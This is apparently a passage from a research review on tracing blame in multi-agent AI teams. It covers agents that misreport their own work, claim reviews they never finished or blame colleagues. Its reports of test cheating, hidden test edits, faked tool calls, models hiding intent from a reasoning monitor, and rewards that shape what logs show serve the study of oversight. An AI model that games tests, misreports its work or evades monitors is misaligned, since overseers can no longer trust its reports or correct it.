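Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". That figure is the relative gain in finding the exact step, where accuracy rose 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%. Accuracy in naming the agent rose 12 points, a relative gain of 22%. In these tests the model had the correct answer to each task. When it didn't have the answer, step accuracy with a full trace fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

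Early errors are hard to find even with a full trace. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found 52% of the errors in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later. Missing early errors is a serious weakness because Magentic-One's decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors tend to come early in Who&When too.

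### Is there a single decisive error?

All these accuracy figures assume that the label is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) disputes that a failure has only one correct label. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked any that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and just 16.2% by all three. The experts could reasonably differ about what the team should have done. For instance, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

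Therefore, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and compare this with a ranking that a language model produces over several attempts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs, where a random ranking scores 0.13, and 0.79 on CaptainAgent's, where a random ranking scores 0.31. They conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because of the benchmarks, not a lack of ability.

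That goes further than the evidence. In and colleagues tested newer models than GPT-4o, and newer models also do better against single labels. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have disagreed partly about how serious a mistake has to be, rather than about which one caused the failure. People can agree well on a single step in some settings. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled the critical error in runs from two other benchmarks. Their agreement was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

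The underlying objection still holds for many runs. If two steps are equally defensible as the cause of the failure and the benchmark accepts only one, a judge that picks between them at random will score 50% without ever giving a bad answer. Scores against a single label can therefore be too low, just as planted clues can make them too high.

Tracing a failure is also harder because papers define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues define it as the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent fails to do so. On the payment program, the decisive step would be the reviewer's approval at step 58 under their definition, but the researcher's notes at step 12 under Who&When's. A judge that gave the same answer under both definitions would be wrong under at least one, and a client relying on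 the verdict would bill a different firm depending on which definition was used.

### The check that never happened

None of these benchmarks identifies shirking. Their labels name an agent or a step, and some also give a type of error or an explanation. They don't record how much effort the missing work would have taken or whether the agent could have done it. Who&When Pro comes closest, because its 18 types of error include failures of verification. But the researchers caused its errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, so an agent that skips a check isn't doing so to save effort.

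Who&When's definition also makes a skipped check unlikely to count as the decisive error. Skipping a check matters only if there was a mistake to find. If an earlier agent made that mistake, correcting it would also have saved the run, so the earlier step is chosen. The reviewer's omission is chosen only if no agent was at fault before it, for example if the payment service's documentation was wrong and only running the program would have exposed this. A reviewer that never checks anything could therefore avoid being named in any of its team's failures.

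The reviewer is responsible under Chen and colleagues' definition, provided the judge knows what the reviewer was supposed to do. That information is in the reviewer's instructions, which a log of outputs leaves out. Even with the instructions, the judge has to notice that the log has no entry for a test the reviewer never ran, and decide where the test belonged. If the reviewer took five turns before approving the program, it could have run the test in any of them, but an exact-step score would count only the labeled turn as correct.

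Some methods account for omissions. DeFA's list of suspects can include a step where an agent left out a necessary operation, and In and colleagues' experts wrote down what the agent should have done at each step they marked. But their accuracy figures combine omissions with other errors, so they don't measure how often a judge finds a missing check.

Comparing runs can reveal an omission that no single log makes obvious, as in the invented case of the reviewer that skipped its test in nine of ten failures. This works only if the reviewer sometimes runs the test. If it never does, the test is missing from successful and failed runs alike.

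An overseer that already suspects the reviewer can use reruns to apply the earlier tests for inability, deference, vague instructions and saved effort. For example, it can restart the payment run just before step 58 and tell the reviewer to run the program. If the reviewer then finds the fault in most reruns, inability is an unlikely explanation.

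## Can an auditor rely on what the agents report?

An overseer needs access to the failed system to rerun a task, and needs somebody to hand over the trace to read it. If three firms supply the researcher, coder and reviewer for the payment program, the client may get neither, because each firm decides what its agent sees and passes on. The client may get only a filed report from each agent, which is the agent's own written account of its step. That report can include a conclusion, such as "the fault was already in the researcher's notes". An auditor deciding which firm should pay is then reading the opinions of agents that may themselves be at fault.

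Reports often replace traces inside a single company too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who delegate a long job usually return to a report instead of following each action. An agent that resumes the job in a new session also depends on records from earlier sessions.

### Reports against documents

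Arslan's supply-chain experiment tested how the wording of a duty affects six agents. In its second stage, an auditor, Alibaba's mid-sized model Qwen3-30B, had to name the step where the planted defect entered. The defect entered at each of the first five steps equally often.

In one condition, the auditor read the agents' reports and the initial documentation. In each report, the agent stated whether it had flagged an anomaly, the anomaly's type, which step it suspected, and the evidence in its own words. In the other condition, the auditor read the raw documentation of the same runs.

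| Agents in the chain | Auditor reads | Names the right step | Names a step that some agent proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Filed reports | 26.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Raw documentation | 63.9% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Filed reports | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raw documentation | 63.3% | 65.3% |

An auditor that always named the same step would be right 20% of the time, so GPT-4.1 mini's reports barely helped the auditor. Claude's reports also lost some information, though the auditor's accuracy doesn't show it. Identifying one step out of five takes about 2.3 bits of information. The auditor's verdicts carried 1.06 bits when it read the documentation of Claude's runs and 0.81 when it read the reports. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 1.07 and 0.07.

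In 59.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's runs, no agent had named the true origin. The auditor was right in only 4.1% of these when it read the reports, which is far worse than guessing, but in 60.3% when it read the documentation. For Claude's runs of this kind, the figures were 8.7% and 69.4%. If at least one agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it from the reports 70.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini and 80.6% for Claude. (Claude's correct suggestions were worth having, since the documentation of those runs gave only 69.1%.)

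### Deleting one clause

Reports and documentation differ in many ways, so to find out what was misleading the auditor, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from every report.

| Agents in the chain | Agents' suggestions | Runs | Right step with the clause | Right step without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | None right | 5,864 | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
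| GPT-4.1 mini | At least one right | 3,988 | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None right | 2,407 | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | At least one right | 6,439 | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

None of the four changes is plausibly due to chance. With the clause, the auditor had been copying the agents. When GPT-4.1 mini's agents were all wrong, it picked one of their suggestions 94.4% of the time, compared with 3.4% without the clause.

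An agent might also name the culprit in its free text, so Arslan repeated the analysis without the runs where the agent named the true step or the responsible company. This removed four GPT-4.1 mini runs, and the gain for that model stayed at 41.2 points. It removed nearly a third of the Claude runs, and the gain fell to 20.1 points. The gain for GPT-4.1 mini depended heavily on where the defect entered, ranging from under 10 points at the first two steps to 72.7 at the fifth.

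The clause explains a large part of the failure but not all of it, because the auditor still did better with the raw documentation (60.3%) than with the shortened reports (45.2%). Arslan calls this test exploratory. The groups in the table also depend on what the agents suggested, so they aren't random samples of faults.

### When the clause is worth keeping

Deleting the clause helps when the agents are wrong and hurts when they are right. Arslan combines the two effects in a rule:

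Δ = P(wrong) · Δ|wrong + P(correct) · Δ|correct

Here Δ is the overall change in the auditor's accuracy. P(wrong) is the share of runs where no agent named the true origin, and Δ|wrong is the change in accuracy in those runs. The other two terms are the same quantities for runs where at least one agent named the true origin.

GPT-4.1 mini's agents were all wrong in 5,864 of 9,852 runs, or 59.5%:

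Δ = 0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7 = +18.6 points

Claude's agents were all wrong in 2,407 of 8,846 runs, or 27.2%:

Δ = 0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0 = +0.7 points

These results don't match the overall changes that Arslan reports, which are +9.5 points (from 26.0% to 35.5%) for GPT-4.1 mini and +0.3 points for Claude. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but the overall figures may cover a different set of runs. The rule is therefore a better guide here to whether deletion helps than to how much it helps.

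For GPT-4.1 mini, deletion helps on balance once the agents are all wrong in more than 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7), or 26%, of runs. For Claude the threshold is 25%, and its agents were all wrong only slightly more often than that. An overseer can estimate how often its own agents are wrong by planting faults in test runs, provided the test runs resemble the real ones. Arslan also suggests a compromise in which agents record conclusions in a separate field that the overseer can withhold from the auditor and still show to everyone else.

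### Stronger auditors and a second industry

A better auditor might be expected to ignore bad suggestions. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and then with the original auditor on a software delivery chain whose six steps, from taking in the source code to releasing the program, belonged to six vendors. These are the results for runs where no agent had named the true origin:

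| Test | Agents in the chain | Right step with the clause | Right step without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software chain | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

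The clause did harm in all six tests. Only Sonnet 5 resisted it to any real degree, and only with Claude's reports.

The effect of deleting a correct suggestion varied much more. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the two stronger auditors lost 30.0 and 17.5 points, while with Claude's reports their losses were too small to distinguish from zero. On the software chain, the deletion caused no clear loss with either model's reports. Arslan's explanation is that the software records contain enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault unaided, so even a correct suggestion adds little. Both chains are synthetic, and nobody has run the test on a working pipeline.

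### Accusations when nothing went wrong

Arslan also gave the auditor reports from runs without a defect, and told it that a defect might or might not exist. In 7,996 of these runs every agent had stayed silent, and the auditor accused nobody. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor almost never accuses anyone unless an agent has done so first. But accusing nobody was correct in those runs, so they can't show whether the auditor would notice a defect that every agent had missed.

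The more worrying runs are the ones where an agent had raised a false alarm. The auditor then named an innocent company 34.4% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini's chain and 62.6% for Claude's. It named a company in only about 40% of the runs with a real defect. (Some of those runs probably contained no alarm at all, which would lower the figure.)

The auditor's low score from reports was also partly due to its instructions. In the main comparison, the auditor was told that somebody had introduced a defect. On defective runs by GPT-4.1 mini's agents, it was right 26.0% of the time with that wording and 38.2% with neutral wording.

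### Judging by output rather than effort

An auditor with accurate reports still has to decide how much to blame each agent. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave ten language models short descriptions of two contestants trying to lift a box. Each description stated the contestants' strength, effort (the percentage of that strength used) and force (strength times effort). In one case, both contestants have a strength of 5. One uses 20% of it and the other 60%, so their combined force is 4 and they can't lift a box that weighs 5. The models rated each contestant's blame from 0 to 10.

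People's ratings depended on how hard each contestant tried and how much harder they could have tried, while most of the models' ratings depended on force. The difference appeared mainly after failures, and it shrank as models got larger.

This matters for telling shirking from inability. A contestant with a strength of 2 at full effort produces the same force as one with a strength of 10 at 20% effort. An auditor that judges by force would blame them equally, though only the second held back. The newest model in the study is from 2024, and current ones may do better. The study's models were also told each contestant's strength and effort, which an auditor can't reliably get from filed reports.

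### Do agents blame others to protect themselves?

An agent that flagged a defect in Arslan's supply chain also named a suspected origin. The raw figures look like self-protection, since agents were much less accurate when the fault lay with their own company:

| Agents and number of companies | Right when the defect began in the agent's own company | Right when it began in another company |
|---|---|---|
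| GPT-4.1 mini, three | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, six | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six | 18.5% | 63.8% |

However, an agent in the company where the defect began also tends to be close to the defect. With six companies, it is the agent at the step where the defect began. It finds the defect in the material it receives, so it naturally suspects an earlier step. Arslan therefore compared agents at the same distance from the defect.

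In the version where one company owned all six steps, no agent had another company to blame, yet accuracy among agents one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the defect had entered. With three companies, agents in the same positions scored almost the same (97.6% instead of 97.7%, 1.6% instead of 5.4%, and 17.3% instead of 16.4%), so company boundaries did not explain the differences in accuracy.

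Much of what looked like self-protection in GPT-4.1 mini was a fixed tendency to blame the first step. When a document was missing, the model blamed that step in 95% of its attributions, wherever the omission had occurred. The rate was 97% for missing quality-control sign-offs and 88% for missing final release checks, though one would expect both to come from later steps. An auditor who counted accusations would have concluded that the raw-material supplier caused nearly every omission.

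The control rules out loyalty to a company in this set-up. It can't show whether agents hide their own mistakes, because Arslan planted every defect.

### The same log in two roles

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested self-serving blame more directly. They showed a model the same log twice, once telling it that it was an agent in the log and once that it was reviewing another agent's work. The model had to say whether the cause of the failure lay with that agent or outside it. These are some of the results for 100 logs of a planner working with an executor:

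| Model | Blames outside causes only as the agent | Blames outside causes only as the reviewer | Same answer in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 68 |

All four models leaned towards excusing an agent when told they were that agent. If they had simply been inconsistent, the first two columns would be about equal. But Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write the logs so that either answer was defensible, so the result shows only that the role biases the answer. The bias could equally come from harsh reviewers or defensive agents.

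Training can reduce the bias. Li and colleagues used questions about financial data where the true cause was known: either the agent hadn't received the evidence it needed, or it had reasoned badly. On these, Qwen3-4B excused itself as the agent and blamed the agent as the reviewer in 22.7% of cases. A version trained with rewards for naming the right cause did so in 5.4%. (The prompts asked for a defensive agent and a critical reviewer, so they created some of the original gap.)

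A model may rate its own work too favorably when it judges that work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code and other actions as safer or more correct when the action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that the action was its own had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and it inflated ratings of bad code more than those of good code.

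When a model rated patches in a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working patch a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This figure fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. An agent usually files its report from the conversation in which it did the work, so its opinion of its own step is likely to be too favourable. A simple remedy is to have a model judge the step in a new conversation.

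*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when agents shared responsibility for a real outcome. Pairs of agents running Llama-3.3-70B chose how much risk to take in a foraging game, then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent's claimed share of credit exceeded its accepted share of blame by 0.031 on average, compared with 0.081 for people. This result comes from a single model playing assigned personalities.

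### Claiming work that never happened

Besides blaming a colleague, an agent can mislead in its report by claiming work it didn't do. An overseer can check that claim against a trace without knowing why the agent made it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Their reports on those incomplete reviews varied by model:

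| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 27% | 53% |

The false claims hid worse reviews. Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

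In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the lead agent to use subagents made reviews more complete but did not make reports more honest. When a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The lead agent may be repeating what its subagents told it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own warning that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

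The files fitted within every model's context window, so skipping them looks more like a lack of effort than an inability to read them. However, the rates come from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made large and complex because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

False claims are also common in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. The agent had done real work, and nothing in the case suggests that it knew its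 report was false.

Bad work can be hard to tell apart from bad reporting. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a very small check of ten fixes that agents in a working system had declared successful. Four failed verification. In two of those four, the fix wasn't in the file the agent had named, so the agent had either edited the wrong file or written down the wrong name.

Auditors can catch many false claims if they have a record of the agents' work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the report and the record. It caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked whether it could find any, and 87% when given a procedure that compared each claim with the record. With the procedure, 91% of its alarms were correct. Earlier results were much worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models with five prompting strategies on a benchmark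 of customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at detecting false reports of success. The judges relied on the same confident closing language that made those reports misleading.

### False reports and motive

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in a way that doesn't require guessing what the agent intended, and most of the evidence on false reports should also be read without inferring intent. An agent may give a false account because it misread its own record, repeated another agent's claim or learned in training that confident reports score well, and the report would look the same in each case.

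The training explanation has some support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then rewarded o3 for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training rewards were the cause. Advani found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, which seems to conflict with the idea that agents bluff mainly when honest work takes more effort.

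Deliberate deception is easier to infer when an agent alters the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a security test. Smyth and colleagues recount that METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scoring program to inspect their records. A misreading can't easily explain a faked tool call, but these agents were trying to deceive a scorer rather than blame a colleague.

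To test for self-protective blame, an experimenter would have to let an agent make a real mistake, keep the record of it fixed, and vary only what happens to the blamed agent. If the agent accused its colleagues more often when the blamed agent would be replaced than when blame had no consequences, that would be evidence of a self-protective motive. Neither Arslan nor Li and colleagues varied the consequences of blame.

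## Do agents behave differently when their work is visible?

A trace helps an overseer find out why a run failed. It might also prevent some failures, if agents skip fewer checks when someone can see which ones they skip. The experiments on social loafing showed that people respond this way.

Switching on a log does not by itself change a language model's behaviour, which depends on its weights and the text it reads. The log can affect behaviour through a payoff, if the agent gains or loses according to what is recorded. The agent may also read in its prompt that somebody will look at its work, which can change its behaviour even if nothing follows from the look. Finally, the developer may score the records and use the scores in later training, so that the next version behaves differently without ever reading about a log. These routes overlap, because a payoff usually reaches an agent through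 its prompt or its training.

Turning on a log should not change how a deployed model behaves if its weights are fixed and it isn't told about the log. It may have learned in training that people often record its work, but that would affect its behavior equally whether the log is on or off. Logging a team of such models should therefore help an overseer diagnose failures, but not reduce how many occur.

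### One added sentence

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, separated the effect of a log from the effect of being told about it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 60 small programming tasks that came with tests. In each task, one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. An agent could pass only by cheating, which it did by writing a special case for the faulty test. Software outside the agent's reach recorded every tool call in every run, and only the prompt differed:

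| Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks on which the agent cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| A notice that an AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

The agents that cheated 22 times were just as visible as the others, so the log alone didn't stop them. The reductions are too large to be plausibly due to chance, and when Ghosh repeated the comparison, the agent cheated on 24 tasks with no notice and 6 with "This session is recorded". On the ordinary versions of 30 of the tasks, it passed 29 without an added sentence and 28 or 29 with each of them. The notices therefore didn't reduce honest work much, although only a large drop would be detectable with so few tasks.

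It isn't clear that the agent was avoiding detection. The most effective sentence forbids the cheat without mentioning an observer. The other sentences may have worked the same way, by reminding the agent that cheating is unwelcome. Ghosh concludes that the data can't distinguish this explanation from an expectation of being caught.

A further test gave the agent a second tool, which the prompt falsely described as private and unrecorded. An agent trying to avoid detection might have used this tool to cheat. The agent cheated on 4 of 60 tasks by writing special cases into its program, but never used the private tool to write them. But a special case stays in the submitted program whichever tool wrote it, so using the private tool would have done little to hide it. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate shift toward the private tool.

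Such a notice has to be in place before the task starts. Ghosh examined 55 cheats across three Claude models, and 16 of them were already in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any tests.

These results show that a sentence about visibility can change what an agent does, but not that it makes the agent work harder. The tasks were impossible to pass honestly, so the agents weren't shirking. They also worked alone, and Ghosh tested the notices almost entirely on one model.

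### Putting a name on a warning

Malenfant tested a form of visibility inside a team. Agents in the moral hazard game post warnings about each other's cases. These warnings are normally unsigned, but in half of this experiment's games they carried their author's name. Thirteen open-weight models, untrained on the game, each played 45 matched pairs of games.

On average, signatures lowered team success by 2.56 percentage points and the query rate by 0.17 points. Neither change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Ten of the models never succeeded with or without signatures, so their results couldn't show a fall. The other three differed:

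| | Team success, unsigned | Team success, signed | Change in query rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3.1-32B | 28.9% | 6.7% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.9% | 13.3% | −5.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0% | 4.4% | +3.3 |
| Average | 19.3% | 8.1% | −1.1 |

OLMo's drop looks large, but the test for a single model compared only three batches of games, so its p-value couldn't fall below 0.25 however big the effect. Malenfant also warns that a non-significant result doesn't show that signatures make no difference.

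If the drop is real, it doesn't look like shirking. The three models queried almost as often with signatures as without, so most of the loss must have come later, when agents passed on the information or used it. Training changed the effect. After SmolLM3 learned from scripted examples, its teams succeeded in 75.6% of games with unsigned warnings and 57.8% with signed ones. Teams using a version that also had reinforcement learning succeeded in 64.4% of games with unsigned warnings and 66.7% with signed ones.

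The experiment is a weak test of accountability because agents neither gained nor lost anything by being identified. There were also only two agents, so a warning about one agent's case could come only from the other, and a signature added almost no information. Malenfant also didn't run this test on any of the frontier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

### When agents can see one another's effort

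Colleagues may see an agent's work even if the overseer doesn't. The economist Eyal Winter showed in 2010 that this visibility can make a team cheaper to motivate, depending on how the members' tasks fit together.

Suppose a coder works first and a reviewer second. If either agent exerts effort, this lowers its payoff by c and raises the chance that its own step succeeds from 0.5 to 0.9. Each agent receives a bonus if the project succeeds, which requires both steps to succeed.

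If the reviewer works regardless of what the coder does, the coder's effort raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.81. The coder therefore needs a bonus of at least c/0.36, or about 2.8c, and so does the reviewer. The coder needs less if the reviewer can see whether the coder worked. With a bonus of 2.8c, the reviewer works if the coder did. If the coder shirked, the reviewer shirks too, because its effort would raise the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.45, which is too little to justify the effort. Shirking by the coder would therefore reduce the chance of success from 0.81 to 0.25, so a bonus of c/0.56, or about 1.8c, is enough to make the coder work.

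If one successful step is enough for the team to succeed, visibility instead encourages the coder to shirk. Suppose each agent's bonus is 10c. If the reviewer sees the coder shirk, it works, because its effort raises the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.95. If it sees the coder work, it shirks, because its effort would add only 0.04. The chance of success is therefore 0.95 whether or not the coder works, so the coder shirks and saves c.

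Many teams of AI agents combine both situations. A reviewer that only approves or rejects a program depends on the coder's effort, while a reviewer that repairs the program can replace some of that effort. The argument also assumes that agents respond to both their own payoffs and what they see their teammates do.

### A saboteur in the kitchen

Heo and colleagues had four agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, play a cooking game in which they could read every agent's recent actions. The agents had separate jobs, such as delivering tomatoes or managing the pots, and had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible. They could also talk in a shared chat.

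The experiment had 720 episodes, a quarter of them without a fault. In the other 540, one agent had hidden instructions to disrupt the team. It either promised one thing and did another, took over its colleagues' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. Half of the episodes used a mild monitoring prompt, which asked agents to point out bottlenecks. In those episodes, the other agents nearly always named the culprit:

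| What the disruptive agent did | Episodes in which a colleague named it | Episodes in which one message named it and described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Broke its promises | 90% | 61% |
| Took over colleagues' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Left ingredients in awkward places | 97% | 31% |

Naming the culprit wasn't enough to help the team. Teams recovered most clearly from broken promises and hardly at all from misplaced ingredients, even though they named the culprit most often when an ingredient was misplaced. In those cases, agents tended to repeat an order, such as telling the culprit to bring a tomato slice, without working out where the slice had gone. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on a message that both names the culprit and diagnoses the problem. But this is a correlation, and a misplaced ingredient may be both harder to diagnose and harder to recover from, whatever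 anyone writes in the chat.

Under a stronger prompt to identify who was causing a breakdown and address that agent directly, agents made an average of 5.0 soups instead of 8.0 in episodes without a fault. They mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

The same prompt appeared to help against misplaced ingredients, raising the average from 2.7 soups to 4.8, but that gain is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the mild prompt averages 7.4 soups without a fault and 4.7 with misplaced ingredients over all three kitchen layouts, and Heo and colleagues don't explain the difference between 2.7 and 4.7. Compared with those averages, the stronger prompt would still reduce output by about a third when there is no fault, but would barely increase it when ingredients are misplaced.

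The experiment can't show whether agents work harder when colleagues can see them. Every team had access to the action records, so there was no comparison group, and the disruptive agent followed its hidden instructions whatever the others said. Teams could recover only by working around it. When it broke its promises, nearly half of the correcting messages had the speaker take over a task instead of telling the disruptive agent what to do. This helps the team finish the soup, but, like the coder whose reviewer steps in, an agent that could learn from these episodes might discover that its colleagues will do its work.

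### Work that leaves no entry in the log

A log rarely captures all the work that matters. It can record that a reviewing agent ran the tests, but not how carefully the agent thought about the code. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, a worker who divides effort between several tasks shifts it towards the rewarded ones.

Suppose a reviewing agent has a budget of ten steps. It can use them to run tests, which the log records, or to look for faults that the tests don't cover, which leaves no entry. Both kinds of work are necessary, so let the value of the review be the number of logged steps multiplied by the number of unlogged ones. The agent's score is this value plus a bonus b for each logged step. If it takes t logged steps, its score is:

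t(10 − t) + bt

The score is highest at t = 5 + b/2:

| Bonus per logged step | Logged steps | Unlogged steps | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of 10, the log shows twice as many test runs as before, and the review is worthless. The bonus can only do harm here because the agent always uses its whole budget. If the agent would otherwise leave half its steps unused, a small bonus might lead to enough extra testing to be worthwhile.

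Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes offer little or no incentive for measurable work, to protect work that it can't measure. The employer can also split the two kinds of work into separate jobs. For example, one agent could earn a bonus for running the tests, while another reads the code with no such bonus.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, describe a similar distortion in training. They trained small models, with one to two billion parameters, against two automatic graders, neither of which checked facts. One grader rewarded displays of diligence, such as lists of resources to consult. The two models trained on it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The other grader rewarded confident details. In 97% to 100% of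 tests, models trained on it invented details about things that don't exist.

Models that started out the same learned opposite habits, depending on what their grader rewarded. They worked alone, and nobody scored a log of their steps. But a developer who rewards signs of careful work in such a log could cause the same problem, much as rewarding successful tool calls leads to redundant calls.

### Signs of a check without the check

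A log can also make it look as if an agent did a check that didn't really happen. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the test file, and then restored the test, leaving no sign of the change in the final files. A log of only the test results would have shown that Sonnet ran the tests, but not that it had disabled one. The prompts for two of these runs included one of the added sentences, which in one run was "This session is recorded." Sonnet may have disabled the test only to see whether the others passed.

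In a separate set of 40 runs, the agent had to write a report and keep its test logs. In five of them, the agent's first command wrote both the program and a report that the tests had passed, before the agent had run any. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before it finished, so the early claims did no harm in these runs. But a colleague that read one of these reports before the correction, and skipped its own check because of it, would have relied on a test that nobody had run.

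Training that penalises misconduct found in an agent's records can teach the agent to hide the misconduct rather than stop. Ghosh summarises a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor caught 95% of two kinds of cheating when it could read a model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only actions and outputs. After too much training against the monitor, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while continuing to cheat. A developer who penalises every skipped check that appears in a trace runs a similar risk, because the agent can improve its score either by doing the checks or by changing what the trace shows.

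### Audits with consequences

The visibility of an agent's work matters when the work is audited and the result has consequences. We found no experiment that varied how often a team of language-model agents was audited or what the consequences were, but a few studies come close.

Wang and colleagues varied audits while training a single model. Normally, an automatic grader with known weaknesses scored each answer. In an audit, a more reliable score replaced the grader's, and the model received a penalty if the grader had overrated its answer by more than a set margin. The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the penalty rate together, keeping their product at 1. If only the average penalty mattered, all these schemes would work equally well.

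They then had other models compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

| Chance of an audit | Fine rate | How often the judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than no audits. On average, a tenfold increase in the chance of an audit raised the preference rate by 3.9 percentage points.

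Part of the reason is that a rare but enormous fine lets a few answers dominate a training update, which makes learning erratic. That wouldn't apply to an agent with fixed weights that reads about the penalty in its prompt. Frequent audits also provide more accurate scores for training, though this probably explains only part of the gain. With a 5% audit rate and no fine, the preference rate was 68.0%, less than halfway from the rate without audits to the rate with the same audits and a fine.

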